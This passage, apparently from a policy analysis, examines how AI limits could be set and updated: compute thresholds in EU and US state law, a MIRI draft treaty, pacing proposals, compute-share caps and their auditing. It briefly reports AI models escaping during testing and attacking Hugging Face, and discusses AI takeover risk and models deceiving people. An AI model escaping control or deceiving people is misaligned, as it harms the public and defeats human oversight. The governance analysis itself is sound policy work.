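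An AI treaty could copy the definition by purpose and forbid, for example, developing any model for the purpose of making pathogens. Such a ban would hold however much methods improved. It would be much harder to apply than a ban on chemical weapons, because the quantity of a chemical indicates its purpose. A laboratory may need a few grams of nerve agent to test an antidote, but nobody needs tons of it for that. A general-purpose model has no comparable measure, since the same files can help a doctor or a poisoner. Negotiators would still need a list or a number to tell inspectors what to examine, and that list or number would go out of date.

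### Compute thresholds in AI law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold of 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", but a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It could therefore designate a model such as Kimi K2.5 without changing the threshold.

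The Act also requires the Commission to change the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation it writes under powers given to it by the legislature. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. If neither blocks it, it binds all 27 countries. Parliament and Council can also revoke the Commission's power.

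Judging models one at a time requires staff. The Commission has been able to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026, and its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

Technical standards for the Act have taken longer than changes to the law itself. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and Parliament and Council adopted them on 29 May 2026. One reason for the amendments was a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission had requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. A treaty that relied on an agreed test instead of a FLOP count would depend on similar standards work.

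California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update these definitions. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature does not have to adopt them. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the current definition of a frontier model.

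New York revised its AI law, the RAISE Act, before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the computing-cost test with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

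A revenue threshold holds up better than a training-cost threshold in one respect. As chips get cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations costs less, so a $100 million cost threshold would have covered fewer and fewer companies. But a revenue threshold misses a new laboratory that has billions from investors and nothing to sell, and it would be useless in a treaty between states because a military laboratory has no revenue.

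### A draft treaty with emergency powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text, drafted for MIRI. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, which would stop companies from substantially improving existing models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be monitored. The developer would hand over its code and data beforehand, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

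The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so they set the compute limit low to leave room for error. To stop developers from training in secret, the draft also requires every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. At half speed, 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

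A technical body under a Director-General would run the agreement day to day. An executive council, at first consisting of the United States and China, would sit above it. The Director-General could change the compute thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and either member could veto it. The council could also amend the treaty itself by consensus. Both kinds of change would bind other countries, which would have no vote on either.

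The draft would restrict research so that its ceiling becomes outdated more slowly. The restrictions would cover work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered small clusters, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would class each topic as either prohibited or controlled, and governments would monitor research on controlled topics. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff in total.

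They go this far because algorithms improve threefold a year by their estimate, and sometimes faster. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If the restrictions slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold margin would last 5.7 years instead of 2.1. At 1.2-fold a year, it would last more than twelve.

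The approved list would also help with sudden jumps, because developers couldn't use a new technique in any run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body had added it to the list. Delay by officials would keep the technique out of those runs, whereas delay in updating the chemical weapons lists left Novichok free of inspection.

Progress since 2025 has weakened the plan to police research by watching researchers. The draft lets owners keep running existing models on monitored chips, on the grounds that it wasn't clear the models of August 2025 could do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring how models are used would take more invasive measures than monitoring training. Models now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so an inspector would have to know what the models in a data centre are working on.

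### How much margin a procedure needs

A slow procedure forces the drafters to set a stricter number. Suppose a body reviews a ceiling every T years, and each new number takes w years to come into force. Just before a number gives way to the next one, the information behind it is T + w years old. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the ceiling has to start below the dangerous level by a factor of at least

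m = g^(T + w).

Miotti and Wasil's draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a global limit on training compute. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the limit. With six months' notice, as in the Montreal Protocol, T + w is 1.5 years, so the margin has to be about 5 if methods improve threefold a year and 32 if they improve tenfold. A body that met every month and could act within another month would need a margin of only 1.2 or 1.5. The review conference in MIRI's draft meets every three years, and by itself would need a margin of 27 or 1,000.

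In the pathogen example, the annual procedure could safely allow about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, and the monthly one about 3.3 × 10^27. The monthly procedure would give developers of harmless models more than four times as much compute for the same protection, so industry has its own reason to want a fast regulator.

| Procedure | Who proposes | Who decides | Does it bind those who disagree? | Time from proposal to effect | New frontier models meanwhile, at one every three months |
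|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment of 2007 | Any party | All parties | Yes | Under 15 months | 4 |
| Chemical weapons lists, 2018 to 2020 | Any party | All parties | Yes | Almost 20 months | 6 |
| EU compute threshold | Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Yes | At least 3 to 6 months, plus drafting | 1 or 2, or more |
| California's definitions | Department of Technology | Legislature and governor | Yes | About a year | 4 |
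| New York's amendment of 2026 | Governor and legislators | Legislature and governor | Yes | About a year | 4 |
| MIRI draft, emergency change | Director-General | Director-General, then the United States and China | Yes, apart from those two | Immediate | 0 |

The three-month interval is the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Counting models from every company would make it shorter.

### Notice and emergencies

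Most of the delay in the Montreal procedure is deliberate. Companies need to know the rules before they spend money, and a six-month notice period gives a chemical plant time to change its equipment. AI developers need the same certainty, since one may commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run and would not want the limit lowered partway through. Cutting the notice period therefore weakens the objection that a powerful regulator would be too slow, but strengthens the objection that its rules would be unpredictable.

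One compromise is to apply an emergency cut only to runs that haven't started. The regulator would have to record each run's planned size in advance, or developers would rush to begin very large runs whenever they heard rumours of a cut. MIRI's draft partly follows this approach, because inspectors approve each monitored run before it begins, but its technical body can still order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities during training.

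American drug law has a longer record with emergency powers. The Drug Enforcement Administration can place a new drug under the strictest controls for two years, and extend that by one, while officials decide whether to make the controls permanent. In February 2018 it did so for a family of chemicals related to fentanyl, because makers kept altering the molecule to escape the controls. Congress extended the order several times, keeping the controls in force while it debated them, and made them permanent in July 2025.

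An emergency change under MIRI's draft lapses after thirty days, so a state that prefers the old ceiling can easily restore it by withholding its vote. The draft does not specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again. If an emergency cut instead stood until the council voted to reverse it, the state that wants more compute would have to secure that vote. This would also give one official great power over two governments, so the parties would probably want to cap the size of any single cut.

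### Who ends up holding the power

New York's experience supports the worry that industry will capture whoever sets the threshold. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes came after pressure from technology companies conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The revenue test can still be defended on its merits, because matching California's law helps companies that operate in both states. But the companies a threshold covers follow its details closely, and few other people do. Officials set the 2002 supercomputer threshold in much the same way, to fit a forthcoming server.

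A single state can also use the procedure to extract a concession, as Russia did when it withheld its agreement on Novichok. The result was a longer list, which was harmless. In the Montreal Protocol, the danger came from a voting rule that favoured the biggest users of the chemicals. The 1987 text required a majority that also accounted for at least half of all consumption. In 1990 the parties replaced this with separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries, according to the amended text published by UNEP.

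MIRI's draft has no such balance. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. It does when the United States and China disagree, but if both wanted a higher ceiling, perhaps because their companies were complaining, they could raise it and no other government could stop them. Requiring a wider majority to loosen the limit than to tighten it would close this gap, but could leave the limit too strict for years after the danger had passed.

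Legislatures tend to delegate only part of the power to change these limits. California's legislature lets an expert department recommend changes but makes the decision itself. The European Union's legislature gave the Commission the power to change the numerical threshold, but kept a veto and the right to revoke that power. New York went further in one respect by giving its Department of Financial Services broad authority to write rules.

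The United States also faces a constitutional difficulty. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), environmental lawyers asked a federal appeals court to enforce a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, countries could go on using. The judges refused, holding that decisions the parties make after ratification are not themselves American law, because otherwise the Senate would have delegated lawmaking to an international body. The Protocol's adjustments avoid this problem because Congress had already required the Environmental Protection Agency, through the Clean Air Act, to speed up its own phase-out when the parties speed up theirs. Congress could do the same for an AI treaty by instructing an agency in advance to follow the limit the treaty body sets.

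### Combining a rule with a body

A formula keeps adjusting a limit without anyone's agreement, while officials can respond to a discovery the formula's drafters didn't foresee, provided they notice it in time and don't deadlock. The two approaches can be combined if the formula sets the limit by default and officials decide when to depart from it. For example, the parties could write a ceiling that falls to a third of its previous level each year unless the council votes to hold it, and let the Director-General cut it further in an emergency, by up to a factor of three at a time.

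Suppose the ceiling in the pathogen example starts at 10^27 FLOP, and after six months someone finds a technique that cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten. Scheduled reductions have by then lowered the ceiling to about 5.8 × 10^26, but the dangerous model now takes only 2.3 × 10^26. One emergency cut lowers the ceiling to 1.9 × 10^26, just below the dangerous level. If the council then deadlocks, the ceiling keeps falling at the ordinary rate and stays just below that level. If the technique had cut the compute needed by a factor of fifteen, one emergency cut would have left the ceiling a quarter above the dangerous level, and the Director-General would have needed the power to make a second.

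## Limits on the speed of development

A treaty body with emergency powers can lower a ceiling quickly, but it still has to know where to set it. Negotiators could avoid that question by limiting speed instead, restricting how much more capable AI may become in a given period, whatever level it has already reached.

### Rate and level

Let A(t) be the capability of the best model in existence at time t, with t in years. A limit on level requires A(t) ≤ C, and a limit on rate requires

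A(t + 1) − A(t) ≤ v.

The speed v measures only the change from one year to the next, so it can mean the same thing in a treaty's fifth year as in its first, whereas the ceiling C is tied to the methods in use when the treaty was signed.

Drafters can also choose v without knowing where the danger begins. The frontier on Epoch AI's capability index is rising by about 16.6 points a year. If a treaty halved that rate, a skill that appears 20 points above today's best model would arrive after 29 months instead of 14, and one 60 points above it would arrive after seven years instead of three and a half. In the pathogen example, by contrast, drafters who set a ceiling and guessed the dangerous level three times too high lost a year of protection.

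A rate limit gives people more time at every stage of development but doesn't forbid any stage, so dangerous capabilities still arrive. Parties who want to prevent a capability altogether also need a ceiling.

A rate is also harder to measure than a level, because an inspector has to subtract one uncertain score from another. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score was about 3.5 points either way. If the errors on two such scores are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 5 points (3.5 × √2). The frontier moves about 4 points in three months, so two tests a quarter apart can't show whether a developer is obeying the limit. Tests a year apart could probably tell 8 points of progress from 16, but a developer breaking the limit would by then have been doing so for a year.

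Drafters would also have to decide whether developers can carry forward growth they don't use. Suppose the limit is 8 points a year and a company builds nothing better for two years. If unused growth carries over, the company can then jump 16 points at once, which is what the parties wanted to prevent. If it doesn't, every company has a reason to use its full allowance every year.

Negotiators can avoid some of these difficulties by limiting the inputs to progress, such as the use of AI in research or the computing power available to researchers. Most of the concrete proposals from 2026 do this.

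### From an open letter to a draft law

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week later, Lifland and colleagues took "pacing" to mean moderating when AI above a stated capability level appears in a given jurisdiction.

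Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that OpenAI's models had escaped during testing and attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

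Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought some forms of the second would be legally difficult without government support.

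The first of his two reasons is disputable, since Pachocki attributes only a small part of OpenAI's speed-up to automation and the capability indices showed no break in trend in 2026. A company whose research has sped up has better evidence about itself than outsiders do, but a law would also cover companies whose research AI has not sped up much.

According to Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed with Amodei within hours. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington then called it a hoax.

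### The speed limit in Amodei's November essay

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

The speed limit is a deployment lag of the kind described earlier. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", a company could not use a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei offers the rule as a way to draw a line on a spectrum. At one end are the mundane jobs companies have used AI to do for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other is what he calls full recursive self-improvement,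 in which models would build their own successors with no human intervention or understanding.

Much depends on how an agency defines "significantly". If the threshold were 5 points on a capability index, a company could release a model every few months, each 4 points above the last, and never have to wait. Drafters could prevent this by measuring each model against the newest one that researchers are already allowed to use, so that small gains add up.

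Despite its name, the fifth principle limits the level of capability rather than the speed of development. Parekh describes it as a set of capability thresholds that block the training or use of models whose safety and security have not improved to match. That makes it a conditional ceiling, like Pachocki's perplexity limits. Amodei would also let the government block any release, internal training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, through an administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

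Anthropic immediately adopted a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model files and improve alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). The company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, which also leaves fewer people for capability research.

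Amodei called a six-week delay to a training run "very substantial" for Anthropic, whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months away. The resulting delay to the arrival of dangerous AI is much shorter, because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the run waits. Lifland reports a modelled delay of two or three days.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days per model generation wholly inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations remain before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI from improving itself and taking control. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the company would gain only 6 × 14 = 84 days, and the real gain would be smaller because research continues with older models. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop development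 whether or not its competitors do, and compares the plan to braking slightly while driving through fog near a cliff.

### Bounds on growth in the SAFE AI Act

The first American bill to address the speed of AI development directly is the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives. An outline came out on 19 November with Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would let CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, make companies set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources that go into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require companies to keep stated levels of meaningful human oversight,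 which Hashim reads as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

The clause covers both kinds of speed limit, since CAISI could restrict either the growth itself or the resources that produce it. As Hashim and colleagues quote it, the clause contains no metric or number that could go out of date. It has the companies specify the bounds, so its effect depends largely on how closely CAISI could direct what they specify.

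Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. At the present rate, the frontier would rise by about 25 points on Epoch AI's index before the first limit applied. In foreign policy, the Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid growth in AI capability.

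### Capping the compute that goes into research

According to Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, every measure that slows AI development either reduces an input or makes the inputs less productive. The inputs include compute for training, compute for experiments, and the labour of people and AI systems. Larsen and Dean, who work with the AI Futures Project, propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into capability research. The proposal's website, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), describes the accounting in four steps.

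1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. An entry records the chip type, the hours used and who started the job, and for some kinds of job also the model, the data and the transcript. Entries point to one another, so that an auditor can see which AI agent launched which experiment.
2. The company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent of an hour on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and people then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and estimate how much compute sat idle.
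3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its likely error and short descriptions of about 30 projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen call the result a verified compute allocation disclosure. With it, a company that moves compute out of capability research can prove that it has done so. Their worked example compares a company before and after such a shift.

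| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% | about 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count as capability work, and their total falls from 66% to 20%. The company uses as many chips as before but sells far more of their time to customers, which would help pay for the slowdown. Safety and other research gets nearly three times as much compute.

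The proposal's headline estimate is that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In this explosion, AI systems would build better AI systems in a rapid feedback loop. The estimate is rough, and Larsen and Dean published quickly and are not very confident in any detail. It also assumes that the cap starts on time, and any compute that escapes the audit would shorten the delay.

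A simple calculation gives a delay of similar size. Cutting researchers' share of compute from 66% to 15% leaves them with 4.4 times less. If a company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the world's stock of new AI chips has been growing, researchers under the cap regain their original amount after about 19 months (ln 4.4 / ln 2.5 = 1.6 years). From then on they stay 19 months behind where they would have been. Progress also depends on ideas and labour, which the cap does not limit, so the delay in capability should be shorter than the delay in compute.

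A cap on a share goes out of date more slowly than a cap on FLOP because it scales with the size of the company. But as AI systems take over more of the research, each hour of compute produces more progress, so 15% in 2029 may allow a faster pace than 40% does now. In an earlier post for the same group, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls measurements of capability highly desirable for every pacing proposal, including those that don't strictly need them. A regulator with such measurements could lower the share when capability rose faster than intended and raise it when progress fell behind. The measurement errors described above would then matter less, because a mistake would only change the share somewhat, and no one would have to prove a violation.

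### Hiding research from the auditors

An auditor has to verify both that the visible compute does what the company reports and that the company has no other compute. Lifland points out that a company can cheat by mislabelling jobs the auditors can see or by running forbidden jobs on compute they can't see.

Mislabelling is harder to prevent with a definition. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, and admit that they can't define the category precisely. Read strictly, their definition would put much safety research under the cap, since a better way to stop a model cheating on its tasks often makes it a better product. A looser reading would let a company avoid the cap by relabelling much of its capability research as safety research.

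The published descriptions would help readers catch some of this. The company would draw them at random in proportion to compute. If 5% of the compute outside the cap were really capability work, 30 draws would include at least one such project 79% of the time. At 1%, they would include one 26% of the time, though over a year of fortnightly disclosures the company would almost certainly publish several. But readers would still have to recognise the project from a short description that the company wrote.

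Research is probably easier to hide on outside compute. A company could use a rival's publicly sold model for its own research, or have a contractor buy access to the company's model as an ordinary customer, run research agents on it and send back the results. The company's logs would record the contractor's use as serving customers, which takes up half of all compute after the shift in the example above. Some business customers also pay for the company to store none of their text, so an auditor would have no transcript to read.

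Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not work against companies with a strong motive to evade it. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than it reported. That is still less than a third of the share in their starting example, so a cap with this much error would slow research considerably. It would be less useful to two closely matched companies, because each would wonder whether the other was using the extra six points.

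One proposal would have companies publish through a channel where misreporting is punished, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or regulation with real penalties. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026), who writes on technology and politics, doubts that monitoring works without such penalties. He objects to Amodei's comparison between METR's evaluators inside Anthropic and the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, he argues, and METR can't punish Anthropic. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

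### Overhang

Overhang, the unused capacity that builds up while a limit is in force, can undo much of the delay the limit creates. Suppose a treaty forbids new frontier training runs for one year and restricts nothing else. Companies keep buying chips, so their largest possible run grows fivefold, and researchers keep improving methods, so each FLOP becomes three times as effective. When the ban ends, a company can start a run with fifteen times the effective compute of its last permitted run. Once that run finishes, the frontier is about where it would have been without the treaty.

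The jump in compute after a ban is also dangerous. In the pathogen example, the best model at signing had about an eighth of the dangerous model's effective compute. The first training run after the ban would have nearly twice as much as the dangerous model, and testers would have seen no model in between.

If the treaty also slows research, so that methods improve only 1.5-fold during the year, the first run afterwards would have 7.5 times the earlier effective compute instead of fifteen. At fifteenfold growth a year, the missing factor of two equals about three months of progress (ln 2 / ln 15 = 0.26 years). So about three months of the year's delay would remain after the treaty ended.

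Lifland calls the stored-up methods a software overhang and gives two reasons to avoid it. Progress would jump suddenly when regulators approved a training run, and someone might steal the methods before they were used. These are the AI Futures Project's main arguments for limiting research as well as training, and they prompted the group's reservation about Pachocki's perplexity limits.

### Caps and lags compared

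The group has estimated how much time several of these measures would gain. Two of the milestones, both from its forecasting model, are an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research, and, later, an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Delay to what |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
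| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks, then 4 weeks | Automated AI research, then white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months, then 3.5 to 5 months | The same |
| 15% cap on capability compute from January 2027 | About a year | Intelligence explosion |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the last row uses a different milestone. For the waiting periods, Lifland gives medians of wide distributions. He also generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027, which Amodei's wording would not require. For the six-week delay, he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. All the estimates come from one group that favours slowing down, although its estimates for Anthropic's measures do little to support the case for doing so.

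A lag gains little time at first because it slows research only to the extent that AI does the research. A laboratory in which people still choose the experiments can continue with assistants that are a few months behind. A compute cap slows experiments whether people or AI design them. The lag matters more as more of the research is automated, which is presumably why the later milestone is delayed more than the earlier one.

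Enforcing a lag requires the same audit. To confirm that no one uses a restricted model for research, an inspector has to account for all of a company's compute and tell internal work from customers' work. A perplexity limit is easier to apply to a single declared model, but the inspector still has to check that there are no undeclared training runs.

### What a year is worth

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Today's models can do both, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how training goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

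The value of a delay depends on how long the safety work will take, and nobody knows that. If the work is equally likely to be finished at any point between one and four years from now, each extra year within that range adds 33 percentage points to the chance of finishing in time. If the range runs from now to thirty years from now, each extra year adds about 3 points. Amodei's hopes roughly fit the first assumption. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

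Larsen and Dean accept that the year of delay their cap would provide is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty or an agreement designed by their own group. The value of a temporary delay depends on how the time is used, and a company or government can easily carry on as usual. The compute cap improves on a plain postponement because it also moves chips to safety work, but it can't make governments negotiate.

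### Limits on risk itself

Compute, test scores and speed are proxies for the chance of a disaster, which is what people care about. In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed limiting that chance directly by setting a maximum, with outside assessors judging each company. Amodei's power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk is a looser form of this limit. A risk limit is the most general kind because a company could meet it by building weaker models, moving more slowly, adding safeguards or guarding its files better. The limit would not go out of date when methods improved, because the assessors would take the new methods into account.

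The difficulty then lies in assessing the risk. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe a month, and two competent assessors put a company's risk at 0.3% and 3%. The ordinary average is 1.65%, so the company must stop. The geometric average, which many forecasters prefer for figures that differ by large factors, is 0.95%, so the company may continue. The outcome depends on how the estimates are combined, and a company ordered to stop would naturally challenge the method.

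Stricter limits require regulators to distinguish between smaller risks. To keep the total risk over three years below 5%, they would have to keep the risk in each month below about 0.14%. No one has a record of AI catastrophes from which to learn to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

Lifland thinks risk assessment currently can't avoid contested judgements of this kind, but he still wants the government to have the power to block models. Leaving the decision to the companies would mean trusting them to weigh the public's risk against their own profit. But he prefers a compute cap to thresholds that depend on matching safeguards. He calls the cap unconditional pacing because the same restriction applies whatever the assessors conclude. Conditional pacing can restrain one company and not another, or the same company one week and not the next. An unconditional cap slows a careful company as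 much as a careless one, but an auditor only has to count chips and sort computing jobs.

### Whether pacing means anything, and whether it would help

The word "pacing" has at least two meanings. The AI Futures Project uses it to mean delaying the date when AI of a given capability appears. Amodei used it in September to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this. A company that sat idle for a year would meet only the first definition, while one whose safety team worked fast enough could meet the second without slowing down. People can therefore endorse pacing and still disagree completely about what a law should require, which may help to explain why Amodei's rivals endorsed it within hours. Karpf complains that Amodei's proposals look roughly like good ideas but "fall apart in the details".

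That criticism was fairer in September than it is now. A 60-day wait and a 15% cap are specific enough for an auditor to check, but "significantly greater capabilities" and "capability research" still need definitions that would hold up in court.

Others object to the delay itself. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, people will die during each year of delay who could have been saved. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could save half of them, a year's delay would lead to about 30 million deaths, or 0.4% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, and assuming a catastrophe would kill all of them, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.4 percentage points.

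Given those figures, someone who thinks the danger is negligible will reject the delay, while someone who believes Amodei's warnings will readily accept it, unless slowing the careful companies would increase the danger by giving careless ones the lead.

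## Whether rivals would accept a limit that moves

Slowing down can increase the danger if it gives careless developers the lead, so most supporters of pacing want rivals to accept a limit together. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin explained in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) why enemies might do so. They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or cheaper to prepare for. Two states can share these interests even if each wants the other to be weaker. In AI, both would lose if an amateur made a pathogen or if one side's model escaped and attacked the other's power grid.

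Two sides can share an interest in a limit without gaining equally from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that governments bring to negotiations (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that successful agreements served more than one. A government seeking advantage wants limits that constrain its rival more than itself.

Others doubt that the shared interest exists. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg 2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the present order while China and Russia want to overturn it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives a reason to think this goes too far. If each side can see the other cheating and respond at once, neither has to trust the other's long-term aims. Trachtenberg's objection is therefore more serious when inspection is weak.

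### A leader and a follower

Suppose two states each have one frontier developer. The leader's best model scores 180 on a capability index and the follower's scores 172. Both gain 16 points a year, close to the present rate at the frontier, so the follower is six months behind. Suppose also the tests are exact and nobody cheats.

| Rule | Who has to slow down, and when | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
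| No limit | Nobody | 8 points, or six months |
| Ceiling at 180 | Leader at once, follower after six months | None |
| Ceiling at 172 | Both at once, and the leader withdraws its newest models | None |
| Ceiling at 190 | Leader after 7.5 months, follower after 13.5 | None |
| Index: 2 points above the best declared model, reset each quarter | Leader at once, follower after a year | None |
| Each side may gain 8 points a year | Both at once | 8 points, or a year |

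If the ceiling is set at the leader's level, the follower can keep advancing for six months, until it has erased the leader's lead. If it is set at the follower's level, the leader has to give up models that its customers, and perhaps its army, already use. Setting the ceiling at 190 makes the treaty easier to sign, because both sides can keep advancing for months. But the leader can work out when its lead will vanish, and can ask for a higher ceiling before then.

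The index lets the leader set everyone's limit. In the example, the leader gains 8 points a year and the follower keeps gaining 16 until it catches up. During that year, the leader could freeze the limit by declaring no new models. It could also have a stronger model ready before the treaty starts and declare it on the first day, which would raise the limit for both. Tying the index to the follower's best model instead would let the follower hold the leader back by declaring no new models while secretly training a better one.

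If both sides face the same speed limit, the leader stays 8 points ahead for as long as the limit lasts. At the slower rate, the follower needs a year to cover those 8 points, twice as long as before. A state that expected to catch up in AI would object to this, as Japan objected to being limited to a smaller navy.

The example probably overstates how fast a follower catches up, since some of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. *America First*, a newsletter post, says it is very plausible that slowing American models would also slow open models from the rest of the world. Even so, the leader gives up more than the follower under any equal ceiling on capability. The leader would accept such a ceiling only if it feared the next models more than it valued its lead, or if it had some other advantage that the ceiling didn't affect.

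### Bargaining again at every revision

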